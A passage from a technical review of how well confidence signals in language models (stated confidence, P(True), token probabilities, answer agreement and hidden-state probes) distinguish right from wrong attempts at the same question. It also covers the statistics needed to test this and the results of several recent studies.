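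To test whether a signal is better than chance, the researcher can shuffle the labels "right" and "wrong" among the attempts at each question. This preserves each question's number of right attempts, and so its difficulty, but breaks any link between the signal and the outcome of a particular attempt. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles that give an AUROC at least as far from 0.5 as the real one. Shuffling across the whole dataset would also remove the differences in difficulty between questions, so a signal that tracked only difficulty could pass the test on pooled AUROC.

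Shuffling tests whether confidence is related to correctness among these attempts at these questions, while resampling estimates how much the average might change with other questions. A strong effect on only two of twenty questions could give a significant result in the shuffling test and still leave a wide interval from resampling.

Shuffling the labels also shows roughly how high the best of many results can be by luck. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* trained a separate probe for each of 22 problems and repeated the analysis with shuffled labels. The average AUROC stayed between 0.44 and 0.54, but the highest AUROC for a single problem ranged from 0.53 to 0.76. A paper that presents its most predictable question as an example should compare it with the most predictable question in the shuffled data.

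### Why a leave-one-out pass rate scores zero

In the example with an easy and a hard question, the leave-one-out pass rate ranked every wrong attempt above every right one at the same question. This happens with any data. If *S* of *k* attempts at a question are right, a right attempt has *S* − 1 right attempts among the others, while a wrong attempt has *S*. Their scores are

$$\frac{S-1}{k-1}\ \text{ for a right attempt and }\ \frac{S}{k-1}\ \text{ for a wrong one}$$

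Wrong attempts score 1/(*k* − 1) higher than right ones, so the within-question AUROC is 0 for every mixed question. Increasing the number of attempts shrinks this difference but doesn't change the order of the scores.

Reversing a score with an AUROC of 0 perfectly separates right attempts from wrong ones. Here, this works only because the score was computed from the other attempts' grades. Anyone who knows the total *S* and the leave-one-out rate can recover an attempt's own grade by subtraction. A predictor trained on both would seem to detect errors perfectly when it had only learned to do this subtraction.

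One way to avoid this is to compute a single pass rate from all the attempts at a question and give it to each of them. The attempts then tie, so the pass rate has a within-question AUROC of 0.5. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* does this for comparisons within a task and uses the leave-one-out rate only for pooled comparisons. The other way is to estimate the pass rate from a separate batch of attempts that the researcher doesn't score. A predictor that combines difficulty with features of the attempt needs one of these methods, because a leave-one-out rate would lower its within-question AUROC by an unknown amount.

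The problem comes from leaving out a grade. Leaving out an attempt's own confidence doesn't change the order of the centred scores, because subtracting the average confidence of the other attempts, instead of the average of all *k* attempts, multiplies every score by *k*/(*k* − 1).

### How many questions and attempts

If confidence has no relation to correctness within questions, the pair-weighted AUROC still varies around 0.5 by luck. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* gives its standard deviation when labels are shuffled:

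$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_q R_q W_q\,(R_q+W_q+1)/12}}{\sum_q R_q W_q}$$

For 100 mixed questions with five right and five wrong attempts each, the sum under the root is 100 × 25 × 11/12, or about 2,292. Its square root is about 47.9, and dividing that by the 2,500 pairs gives a *σ* of about 0.019.

A study has 80% power to detect an effect if it would find it four times out of five. With the usual 5% threshold, this requires a true AUROC of about 0.5 + 2.80*σ*, where 2.80 is the sum of 1.96 for the threshold and 0.84 for the power. The 100 questions can therefore detect an AUROC of 0.554. Other designs give:

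| Mixed questions | Right and wrong attempts at each | Detectable AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 and 5 | 0.620 |
| 100 | 3 and 1 | 0.604 |
| 100 | 9 and 1 | 0.589 |
| 100 | 5 and 5 | 0.554 |
| 100 | 50 and 50 | 0.516 |

Twenty mixed questions are therefore too few to find a modest effect with ten attempts each. Not every question will be mixed, so the researcher also has to start with extra questions. If every question has a pass rate of 0.9, getting 100 mixed questions takes about 154 questions with ten attempts each, and most of the mixed ones will have only one or two wrong attempts.

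The agent study had 142 mixed tasks for one of its models, and its own *σ* was 0.0193, which also gives a limit of 0.554. The study reported that the data were inconsistent with a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or higher but did not rule out a smaller effect, such as 0.53. This is a better way to report a null result than saying the signal contains no information.

When right and wrong attempts are evenly balanced, *σ* is roughly 1 divided by the square root of three times the total number of attempts, so doubling the attempts at each question reduces *σ* as much as doubling the number of questions. But the formula covers only chance variation in the labels. If the signal works on some questions and fails on others, more attempts at the same questions won't show how common each kind of question is. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* had 256 attempts at each of its 22 problems. With balanced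 outcomes, *σ* would have been about 0.008, but the 95% interval from resampling problems ran from 0.481 to 0.562, a standard error of about 0.02. Unbalanced outcomes explain part of the difference, but 22 problems is also a small sample.

### Questions the model always gets wrong

The fourth step of the procedure removes every question that the model always gets wrong. If a model has learned a common myth as fact and repeats it on all twenty attempts, there is no right attempt to compare with the wrong ones. A within-question AUROC of 0.9 therefore does not show whether confidence falls when the model repeats a falsehood it has learned as fact, and such errors may be the ones a user most needs to know about.

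Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, measured how common consistent errors are. They gave 16 open models multiple-choice questions and varied the prompt in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, such as shuffling the options or the worked examples. They called a model consistent on a question if two randomly chosen prompts produced the same answer at least 80% of the time, which requires the model to give the same answer on about nine prompts in ten.

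In one example, a pregnant woman has a fever and joint pain, and doctors are testing her for Lyme disease. Llama3-8B changed its answer when the options were reordered, while its chat version always chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. With one attempt per question, both models would simply be marked wrong. On the medical benchmark that includes this question, two chat models were each about 35% accurate, but one changed its answer with the prompt on 61% of questions and the other on 31%. Most errors on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, were consistent.

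Ganesh and colleagues then tested whether the scores from four error-detection methods, which use signals such as token probabilities and agreement among samples, differ more reliably between right and wrong answers or between consistent and inconsistent ones. For each model, they compared the average scores of right and wrong answers, and then those of consistent and inconsistent answers. They tested each difference across the 16 models on three benchmarks. Scores differed significantly with consistency in 11 of the 12 combinations of method and benchmark, and with correctness in six. On TruthfulQA, all four methods distinguished consistent answers from inconsistent ones, but none distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

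Ganesh and colleagues conclude that the methods detect consistency and not correctness. The first claim is well supported, but the second is too strong, since half of the tests for correctness were significant. A *p*-value also doesn't measure how large a difference is, and averaging the scores for each model discards most of the information about individual answers. The tests also compared answers to different questions, so they don't show how the methods would score right and wrong answers to the same question. But the TruthfulQA result is what we would expect if the methods detect consistency, because wrong answers there are often as stable as right ones. It also fits Koriat's finding that people are more confident when they choose the popular answer, even when it is wrong.

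Varying the prompt might produce an occasional right answer to a question that a model otherwise always gets wrong. But the right and wrong attempts would then come from different prompts, and the difference in prompts could directly affect the model's confidence.

A better option is to show the model a correct answer and the wrong answer it usually gives, measure P(True) or a probe's output for each, and check which is higher. This provides a right-wrong pair for every question with a known answer, including those the model never gets right. The two answers should be similar in length and style, or the scores may reflect how the answers are written rather than their correctness. Taking the correct answers from another model's attempts would help keep the writing similar.

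Supplied answers test something slightly different, because the model didn't write the correct one. A high score would show that the model can recognise the truth, which is different from noticing an error in its own work. The test is also uninformative for some signals. In the study by Ganesh and colleagues, a model's choice was the option with the highest probability after adjusting for length. This adjusted probability would always fail the test, because on every question the model got wrong, it was higher for the wrong option than for the right one. Only a different signal, such as P(True) or a probe, could pass.

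### Other differences between attempts

Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same question holds difficulty constant, but the attempts can still differ in many ways that have little to do with whether the model has detected an error, most obviously in length. In two of the 22 problems in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, the wrong attempts were typically four to six times shorter than the right ones, because the model had answered without working through the problem. A probe could separate right from wrong attempts at these problems within the first few tokens. The probe picked up real information about the attempts, but the length of the finished solution would provide much of it.

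An attempt's format can also affect its token probabilities. Zhou and colleagues found that models assign much more concentrated probabilities to digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation than to words. The logit gap averaged 23.1 for tokens with digits and 14.6 for ordinary words. The later pieces of a word also score higher than its first piece, since there are few ways to finish a word. An attempt with more equations can therefore have higher average certainty than an equally sound one with more prose. When the researchers gave words, digits, symbols and punctuation equal weight in the average, within-question AUROC rose for four of the five models, but only by 0.01 to 0.02.

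An attempt may also reach the model's length limit before giving a final answer. Zhou and colleagues excluded nearly all attempts from which they could not extract an answer, about 3% of the total. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* counted such attempts as wrong. Counting them as wrong makes sense for a user, who needs an answer, but it also raises the AUROC of any signal that distinguishes finished attempts from unfinished ones. Excluding them avoids this but removes some real failures. When many attempts lack an answer, it is worth computing the AUROC both ways.

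Where in each attempt a researcher reads the signal can also distort the comparison. One attempt may have stated its answer by the 500th token while another is still setting up the equations, so a probe at that token has more information in the first. Reading each attempt halfway through makes them more comparable, but the halfway point isn't known until the attempt ends. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* rebuilt a published failure monitor that reads agents' runs at a fraction of their final length. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.63 when it read runs a quarter of the way through, but only 0.57 when it read them after a fixed, similar number of steps. Final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.61, so much of the monitor's apparent ability to predict failure came from information about how long the run would be.

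Fixed reading points have a different problem, which is that short attempts end before the later points are reached. An apparent improvement over time could therefore come from a change in which attempts remain. The agent study checked for this by taking only the runs that lasted at least ten steps and comparing those same runs at each earlier point.

The simplest control for length is to treat length as a confidence signal and report its within-question AUROC. Researchers can also add length to a conditional logistic regression, or compare only pairs of attempts with similar lengths. To test whether a signal depends on the answer itself, they can remove the answer from the part of the attempt they score. When Zhou and colleagues removed it from the last 1,000 tokens of each attempt, the within-question AUROC of the logit gap barely changed, from 0.626 to 0.628.

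### Grading errors

Grading mistakes usually weaken the apparent signal. Suppose a share *a* of the attempts marked right are really wrong, and a share *b* of those marked wrong are really right. If the mistakes are unrelated to confidence, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{observed}} - 0.5 = (1-a-b)\,(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

If half the attempts at a question are right and the grader makes a mistake on 5% of them, *a* and *b* are both 0.05, and a true AUROC of 0.70 is measured as 0.68. If 90% of the attempts are right, the same grader marks, on average, 4.5 right attempts and 9.5 wrong ones as wrong out of every 100. Almost a third of the attempts marked wrong are therefore right, and the measured AUROC falls to about 0.63.

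The same grader would also make many questions look mixed when they aren't. If a model gets a question right on all ten attempts, there is a 40% chance that the grader marks at least one of them wrong. Such a question adds only noise, but it counts as much as any other if questions are weighted equally. Before concluding that a signal fails on easy questions, a researcher should check some of the supposedly wrong attempts by hand.

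Grading mistakes that correlate with the model's confidence can also create a misleading signal. For example, an automatic grader might reject correct answers in an unusual format, and the model might assign lower probabilities to such answers. Confidence would then predict the grade without predicting whether the answer is right.

### One temperature at a time

The result depends on the temperature at which the researcher sampled the attempts. At a temperature of zero (greedy decoding), every attempt is the same, so no question has both right and wrong attempts. As the temperature rises, more questions have both, and the new errors may be of a different kind. Some will come from sampling an improbable token, such as a wrong digit in a sum. Token probabilities could be good at detecting these errors but much worse at detecting those the model makes at a low temperature, when it follows its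 most probable line of reasoning.

A signal could have a higher within-question AUROC at a high temperature even though the model is no better at recognising its usual mistakes. Zhou and colleagues drew all their attempts at a temperature of 0.6. The 256 attempts per problem in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* came from a public dataset whose sampling temperature is unknown, so any difference between the two studies' results could be partly due to sampling. A researcher who wants to know how a signal will perform in use should sample at the temperature that users get. Repeating the procedure at two or three other temperatures would show how much the result depends on temperature.

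## Repeated attempts: stated confidence and token probabilities

Correct attempts tend to have higher confidence than wrong attempts at the same question, but the difference is small for stated confidence and token probabilities. The best evidence comes from two studies that sampled dozens or hundreds of attempts per question, one on ordinary chat models and the other on reasoning models.

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, tried to improve self-consistency, a standard method in which a model attempts a question many times and returns its most common answer. They gave more weight to answers from attempts with higher confidence. This can only help if confidence differs between right and wrong attempts at the same question, so they measured that too. They tested nine open models, with 2 to 123 billion parameters, on about 17,000 questions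 from four datasets. Two datasets contain mathematics problems, one has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and one has varied reasoning puzzles. Each model attempted each question 30 times.

### Four scores for the same attempts

The researchers compared four confidence signals. Two were the model's own ratings of its confidence in an attempt, one given as 0 or 1 and the other on a scale from 0 to 100. The third was P(True), which here is the probability the model assigned to "1" when asked for the 0-or-1 rating. The fourth was response probability, calculated over the whole attempt, including the reasoning. The researchers asked for the ratings after the attempt, so all four signals apply to the same text.

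Their measure of success, within-question discrimination (WQD), is the share of same-question pairs in which the right attempt has the higher confidence. If *R<sub>q</sub>*<sup>+</sup> and *R<sub>q</sub>*<sup>−</sup> are the right and wrong attempts at question *q*, and *N* is the total number of same-question pairs, then

$$\text{WQD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_q \sum_{i \in R_q^+} \sum_{j \in R_q^-} [c_i > c_j]$$

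The bracket equals 1 if the right attempt's confidence *c<sub>i</sub>* is higher than the wrong attempt's *c<sub>j</sub>*, and 0 otherwise. Apart from ties, this is the pair-weighted within-question AUROC. The table shows averages over all models and datasets, with ECE and Brier scores computed after rescaling each signal to improve its calibration:

| Confidence signal | WQD | ECE | Brier score | Computation saved |
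|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 52.2% | 0.005 | 0.187 | 10% |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 56.1% | 0.046 | 0.173 | 30% |
| Response probability | 59.0% | 0.090 | 0.192 | 31% |
| P(True) | 62.3% | 0.030 | 0.182 | 46% |

P(True) scored above 50% for all 36 combinations of model and dataset, ranging from 53.5% to 81.4%. This is good evidence for claim 3, that a signal read from the model can distinguish a right attempt from a wrong one. But P(True) typically scored 62%, which means it still put more than a third of pairs in the wrong order. Larger models weren't consistently better. The 22-billion-parameter Mistral model averaged 72% over the four datasets, and the 123-billion-parameter one averaged 62%.

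P(True) and the 0-or-1 rating come from the same prompt, so comparing them shows how much information the rating loses. A model might assign a probability of 0.97 to "1" after a correct attempt and 0.91 after a wrong one. Its most likely rating is 1 for both attempts, which hides this difference.

Stated confidence on the longer scale did only slightly better, at 56.1%. Zhang and colleagues found a much higher average, 0.74, when they matched questions only by difficulty score, but they also used different models and tasks.

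### The missing rule for ties

The printed formula gives ties no credit, which is hard to reconcile with 52.2% for a score that can only be 0 or 1. If the formula was used as printed, the model rated the right attempt 1 and the wrong attempt 0 in more than half of all pairs. This could happen if, for example, it rated 90% of right attempts 1 and 58% of wrong attempts 0, since 0.9 × 0.58 is 0.522. But such a score would have an AUROC of 0.74 with ties counting half, well above P(True), even though P(True) comes from the same prompt and contains more detail. It would also be strange for such a good score to be the least useful in voting.

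Taubenfeld and colleagues don't state a separate rule for ties. They probably gave ties half credit or broke them at random, in which case 52.2% means pairs in the right order outnumbered pairs in the wrong order by 4.4 percentage points. The same doubt applies to the 0-to-100 rating, since round ratings often tie. It matters much less for P(True) and response probability, whose values are rarely identical.

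### Good calibration, little use in voting

In a confidence-weighted vote, each answer's score is the total confidence of the attempts that reached it. If three attempts reach 12 with a confidence of 0.5 each and two reach 15 with 0.9 each, 15 wins by 1.8 to 1.5, although 12 is more common. Before adding up the confidence scores, Taubenfeld and colleagues also stretched or compressed the differences between them. They tuned the amount for each model and signal on a tenth of the questions.

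A vote among ten attempts weighted by P(True) was as accurate as a plain vote among 18.6, so it needed 46% fewer attempts. Weighted by the 0-or-1 rating, it was only as accurate as a plain vote among 11.1, a reduction of 10%. With ten attempts each, weighting by P(True) raised accuracy over the plain vote by a relative 1.1%. The reduction in attempts is much larger than this gain because plain voting improves slowly as attempts are added.

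The 0-or-1 rating had the lowest ECE of the four signals but saved the least computation. A score with two values is easy to calibrate because it only has to match the accuracy of two groups of attempts, and those groups can differ mainly in which questions they contain. The contrast is weaker with the Brier score, where the 0-to-100 rating was best and the 0-or-1 rating third. WQD put the signals in the order of their savings, while ECE and the Brier score did not. Four signals are too few to prove much, since a random ordering would match one time in 24, but there is also reason to expect the match, because a vote only compares attempts at the same question.

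Some of what P(True) detects may be visible to any careful reader. Two doctoral students looked for signs of poor reasoning in 90 responses, without knowing the model's confidence or the right answers. They found such signs in 67% of the responses with relatively low confidence and 33% of those with relatively high confidence. The reasoning led to an answer that wasn't among the options in 38% of the low-confidence responses and 13% of the high-confidence ones. Calculations were incomplete in 22% and 2%, respectively. A drop in confidence after a visible flaw is still information about the attempt, but it doesn't require the model to know anything a reader couldn't.

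### Token probabilities in reasoning models

The chat models typically wrote a few hundred tokens per attempt. Reasoning models can write tens of thousands, which gives a token-level signal much more text to average over, most of it far from the final answer. Zhou and colleagues tested five open reasoning models on two sets of competition mathematics problems and one of graduate-level science questions. They compared the logit gap with three other measures of how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities are, each averaged over the attempt:

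- Maximum log probability is the logarithm of the highest next-token probability.
- Negative entropy is higher when the probability is concentrated on fewer of the 20 most probable tokens.
- Self-certainty is the average of −log *p* over those 20 tokens. It is high when the alternatives to the top token are very improbable.

The researchers split the right-wrong pairs into those from the same question and those from different questions, and computed the AUROC for each group:

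| Measure | Same question | Different questions | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 0.583 | 0.801 | 0.799 |
| Self-certainty | 0.584 | 0.799 | 0.797 |
| Negative entropy | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.707 |
| Maximum log probability | 0.507 | 0.699 | 0.697 |

On average, 99.05% of all pairs were from different questions, so the pooled AUROC is almost identical to the between-question AUROC. The logit gap is only slightly better than chance at ranking attempts at the same question, although its pooled AUROC of 0.799 would make it look like a useful error detector. AUROC was higher for pairs from different questions than for pairs from the same question in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and measure, and the 95% interval for the difference was above zero in 47 of them.

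Gemma 4-26B comes close to the earlier example of a signal that is backwards at every question. Its negative entropy had a pooled AUROC of 0.588 but a within-question AUROC of 0.422, so wrong attempts tended to look more certain than right attempts at the same question. Someone who saw only the pooled figure and used negative entropy to choose between a right and a wrong attempt at the same question would pick the wrong one more often. When each question counted equally, the within-question AUROC was 0.482, so the reversal came mostly from questions with many right-wrong pairs.

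The advantage for pairs from different questions is partly due to very easy and very hard questions. The share of question pairs that the logit gap ranked correctly by pass rate was 0.740 over all questions and 0.666 over mixed questions alone. The within-question AUROC with equal weights was 0.615, and the 95% interval for the difference between 0.666 and 0.615 included zero. So on questions of intermediate difficulty, the logit gap is only modestly good at ranking either questions or attempts, and it is less clear that it ranks questions better.

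### Early and late in an attempt

Information about the question appears almost immediately, while information about the attempt appears mostly near the end. Zhou and colleagues showed this by computing the logit gap over different parts of the same attempts. In both columns below, chance is 0.5:

| Part of the attempt | Ranking questions by pass rate | Ranking attempts at the same question |
|---|---|---|
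| First 1,000 tokens | 0.723 | 0.500 |
| Last 1,000 tokens | 0.731 | 0.626 |
| Whole attempt | 0.740 | 0.615 |

The first 1,000 tokens rank questions nearly as well as the whole attempt, but they contain no detectable information about which attempts at the same question will succeed. This makes sense if most attempts at a question start in similar ways and go wrong later. The best window for ranking attempts at the same question was the last 5% of each attempt, with an AUROC of 0.651. For Gemma 4-26B, however, the last 1,000 tokens did worse than the whole attempt, at 0.533 against 0.568.

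The researchers designed a voting method around this difference. It samples attempts at a question until 32 of them have an average logit gap above a set threshold over their first 1,000 tokens, or until it has sampled 256 attempts. Harder questions therefore tend to get more attempts. The method then ranks the attempts from smallest to largest logit gap over their last 500 tokens and weights each attempt's vote by its rank, so the least certain attempt has a weight of 1 and the next has a weight of 2.

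In a simulation on stored attempts, the method had an accuracy of 79.54%, compared with 78.71% for a plain vote among 256 attempts, and used 82.4% fewer tokens. But a plain vote among only 32 attempts was nearly as accurate as the vote among 256, at 78.27%, and used 87.5% fewer tokens. The method was 1.27 percentage points more accurate than this smaller vote and used about 40% more tokens.

The late weights produced most of this gain. Choosing the number of attempts from early certainty and then taking a plain vote raised accuracy from 78.27% to 78.44%, and adding the weights raised it to 79.54%. The signal about individual attempts is weaker than the signal about questions, but it contributed more to accuracy here. This may not hold for every model, since the weights helped four of the five and made almost no difference for Gemma 4-26B. The averages are also less reliable because each of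 the two mathematics datasets has only 30 questions but counts as much as the 198 science questions.

### When the most common answer is wrong

Agreement among attempts often looks like a good confidence signal across questions. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) reports average AUROCs for agreement across 16 models, from 0.577 on statistics questions to 0.861 on arithmetic word problems. On the same six benchmarks, the models' stated confidence scored between 0.490 and 0.542. But each question had only one agreement score, so these results show how well agreement distinguishes between questions, not between attempts at the same question.

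A researcher can rank attempts at the same question by scoring each attempt by the share of attempts that reached the same answer. Suppose a model attempts a question ten times, and six attempts reach the same wrong answer while four are right. Each wrong attempt scores 0.6 and each right one 0.4, so every wrong attempt ranks above every right one and the AUROC is 0.

If the six wrong attempts instead split evenly between two wrong answers, each wrong attempt scores 0.3 and the AUROC is 1. The model is right as often as before, and its right attempts could be identical. Agreement ranks a right attempt above a wrong one only if the right answer is more common than that wrong answer. With only two possible answers, agreement therefore ranks right attempts above wrong ones when the pass rate is over one half and below them when it is under one half, as Koriat's consensuality principle predicts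 for people's confidence.

So agreement works within a question only when wrong answers are scattered, and reasoning seems to make them less scattered. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested two sizes of Qwen3, an open model that uses the same weights to answer with or without a long chain of reasoning. It measured the probability that two randomly chosen wrong attempts at a question give the same answer. This probability is 1 when six wrong attempts share one answer and 0.4 when they split evenly between two answers.

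Turning reasoning on raised this probability in all ten comparisons, across both model sizes and five benchmarks. For the smaller model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on a set of mathematics problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on graduate-level science questions. The difference remained when Althoubi used only problems that the model had got wrong at least twice in both modes. But reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of problems that they got right in fewer than half of their attempts fell from 37% to 14% on average, leaving fewer problems on which agreement could favour a wrong answer.

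*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) audits agreement among a model's repeated answers and gives an idea of how often a wrong answer dominates. In 53 sets of runs submitted for a graduate course, three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered science questions and competition mathematics problems 50 times each, giving 265,000 samples in all. Across questions, agreement correlated positively but fairly weakly with whether the most common answer was right, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59 depending on the model, prompt and benchmark.

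The largest model, GPT-4.1, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of its batches of 50 attempts at a science question. That common answer was wrong in 48% of those batches, so a wrong answer had at least 80% agreement in about 37% of all batches. If such a batch contains any right attempts, the AUROC of agreement within it is below 0.2, because at least 80% of the attempts are wrong and rank above every right one.

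The exact percentages are uncertain because the students wrote their own prompts and didn't record which version of each model they used, and because some of the benchmark's answers may be wrong. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 of the science questions with a recorded version of GPT-4.1 and found a similar pattern. On 81% of the questions, at least 80% of the model's answers agreed, but the majority answer was right on only 48% of the questions. Some of the agreement reflects the order of the options. When he shuffled them, accuracy fell from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1, although the sample was too small to measure these drops precisely.

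### What confidence adds to agreement

P(True) could have a good within-question AUROC just by being higher for more common answers, in which case it would add no information beyond the answer counts. Weighted voting can test this. Giving more weight to more common answers never changes which answer wins, so if weighting votes by confidence improves accuracy, confidence must contain information beyond the counts in that sample.

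When there are few attempts, weighting may help only by correcting for the small sample. Suppose a model would answer 12 in 60% of very many attempts, but only four of its first ten attempts give 12. If P(True) reflects how common an answer is in the long run, weighting by it could make 12 the winner, but more sampling would have had the same effect. A better test is whether the weights still help when there are many attempts, and they did in both studies. P(True) raised accuracy by 0.9% of its original value with 30 attempts, and weights from the last 500 tokens raised it by 1.0 percentage point with 256. Plain voting had almost stopped improving by then, gaining less than 0.1 points between 128 and 256 attempts.

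A vote can also fail to benefit from a perfect signal. Zhou and colleagues give an example with one right attempt and four that share a wrong answer. If the right attempt has a confidence of 2 and each wrong one has a confidence of 1, the within-question AUROC is 1, but the wrong answer still wins the weighted vote by 4 to 2. So when a signal fails to improve voting, that is weak evidence that it contains no information about individual attempts.

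Althoubi's results seem to contradict those of the other two studies. He tested seven confidence-weighted voting methods with eight models on five benchmarks, using eight attempts per problem. After correcting for the number of tests, none of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark was significantly better than a plain vote. Weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

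If the two votes differ on 1.5% of problems, that is seven or eight problems in a benchmark of 500 and about one in the smallest benchmark, which has 83. With so few changed answers, the tests could hardly detect an improvement as small as the one Taubenfeld and colleagues found with thousands of questions, especially after a correction for 280 tests. The results do show that any benefit from these methods was small, as the other studies also suggest.

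Choosing the most confident attempt is less accurate than a plain vote, which picks the most common answer. When Taubenfeld and colleagues chose the attempt with the highest P(True) out of ten, accuracy was 4.5% lower in relative terms than with a plain vote. Zhou and colleagues found the same with self-certainty. Choosing the most certain of 256 attempts gave an accuracy of 73.85%, almost five percentage points below a plain vote.

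### Frontier models

All the within-question results above for stated confidence and token probabilities come from open models, most of them fairly small. A limited search found no such results for the frontier models of 2026.

The closest evidence compares different questions rather than repeated attempts at the same question. Ding ran a small check on Anthropic's Claude models, with ten attempts at each of 48 science questions. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer in at least eight of its ten attempts on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Ding didn't compare the model's confidence in right and wrong attempts. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested four reasoning models, including Google's Gemini Flash 3, on four benchmarks. All four models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, by 5 to 26 percentage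 points, but this may be because the wrong answers were to harder questions.

Outsiders could still make the within-question comparison on a closed model by using stated confidence, which doesn't require access to token probabilities.

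## Repeated attempts: probes on hidden states

A probe could find signs of error that do not show up in a model's stated confidence or token probabilities. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) makes the boldest claim, that these signs appear almost as soon as the model starts writing. It reported that a probe could use the first four tokens of a solution to predict whether the solution would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.84. David concluded that reasoning models assess their own chances of success long before they reach an answer.

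### The first four tokens

David gave Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, 1,500 mathematics problems, half from the two easiest levels of a benchmark and half from the two hardest. The model wrote one solution to each with greedy decoding. It solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones.

These pass rates could explain much of the result. A score of 1 for every easy problem and 0 for every hard one would have an AUROC of 0.77. About 73% of the right solutions were to easy problems and 82% of the wrong ones were to hard problems, and the AUROC of a two-valued score is the average of these two shares. The probe's AUROC was 0.77 within the easy half and 0.72 within the hard half, but each half still covers two levels of difficulty, so difficulty could contribute to these figures too.

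David also limited every solution to 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 reached that limit. If solutions that were cut off counted as wrong, the probe may partly have predicted which problems have short solutions.

Four tokens are barely enough to begin a sentence and too few to contain a mistake. A probe can still predict the problem's difficulty from the hidden states at those tokens, because the model computes those states from the whole problem.

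*It's the Problem, Not the Path* tested this explanation on a public dataset with 256 solutions to each of 128 mathematics problems, all generated by the 7-billion-parameter model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The author fed the stored solutions through a compressed copy of the model, recorded its hidden states, and trained a probe much like David's. On a sample of eight solutions per problem, the pooled AUROC after four tokens was 0.849, close to David's 0.84. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong solutions to compare, the same probe had a within-question AUROC of 0.496, with a 95% interval of 0.466 to 0.527. The within-question AUROC was still no better than chance at nine later points, up to 512 tokens.

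Those 22 problems account for 94% of the wrong solutions. The pooled AUROC therefore mostly compares solutions to these problems with solutions to the other 106, which the model nearly always solved. The probe could do well just by recognising the hard problems.

The reconstruction matches David's result at four tokens but not later. Its pooled AUROC fell to 0.59 after 16 tokens and stayed around 0.55 or slightly higher from 32 tokens on, while David's stayed near 0.8 for about the first hundred tokens. The preprint suggests that the hidden states keep a trace of the problem that fades as the model writes. That doesn't explain why David's AUROC stayed high for longer. Part of the reason may be that he had many more problems from which a probe could learn to recognize difficulty. The within-question result at four tokens doesn't depend on this explanation.

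The author's other probe, trained on centred hidden states so that it couldn't simply learn difficulty, did slightly better on problems it had not seen. Its within-question AUROC was 0.490 after four tokens, 0.556 (interval 0.522 to 0.588) after 32, and between 0.52 and 0.54 at later points. So the hidden states do seem to contain some information about the attempt, but very little. The 0.556 is probably a little too high, because it is the highest of ten results from an analysis that the author added after seeing the main results.

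Most of the signal came from three problems, which contained only 84 of the 2,178 wrong solutions. Probes trained separately on each problem had AUROCs of 0.92, 0.84 and 0.78 on these three after four tokens. Two of them are the problems where the model sometimes answered without working anything out. In the third, right and wrong solutions had similar lengths, so the difference seems to be in their content. The probe trained on other problems had an AUROC of 0.33 on this one, so it ranked most pairs of right and wrong solutions backwards. It had not learned from the other problems what distinguished wrong solutions in this one. The probes found no signal on problems that the model got wrong in more than 200 of 256 attempts.

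This is good evidence against reading David's 0.84 as self-assessment, but it comes from one small model, one subject and 22 problems. The compressed copy's top prediction matched the stored token about 91% of the time, so compression may have obscured a faint signal, although the probe still recovered the pooled result. A different kind of probe, or a larger model, could also do better.

### Forty-eight tokens into a logic problem

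*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* found a clearer signal within questions. Its model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs the same 48 layers four times on every token, so the probe can read the hidden states after each pass. Each question is a small logic puzzle, in which the model has to work out from a short list of facts and rules whether a claim is true or false, or can't be settled either way. The author, Jan Kirin, used only attempts in which the model had not stated an answer in the first 48 tokens. On the first set of questions, the probe's pooled AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the log probabilities of the same tokens.

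Kirin then tested how much of this could be difficulty, using 1,164 new questions that needed longer proofs. The baseline included the length of the prompt, the number of steps in the proof and even which option was correct:

| Predictor | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token log probabilities | 0.530 |
| Token log probabilities and question features | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All three | 0.734 |

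Adding the hidden states to the baseline raised the AUROC by 0.053, with an interval of −0.006 to 0.109. This test does not establish whether the probe detects anything beyond difficulty.

The within-question comparison was more informative. Among 73 right-wrong pairs from 43 questions kept out of training, the probe scored the right attempt higher 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. When Kirin scored every question with a probe that had not been trained on it, the share was 71% of 237 pairs, and on the first set it was 68% of 209 pairs. These results support claim 3, that a signal can separate right attempts from wrong ones.

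But the signal seems to depend on when an attempt gives its answer. In 185 of the 237 pairs (78%), the wrong attempt stated its answer first. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the other 52 pairs. Waiting to see which attempt answered later and choosing that one would have been right 78% of the time, more often than the probe. The probe may therefore have detected that the model was about to answer too soon, which is useful to know but different from detecting a mistake in its reasoning.

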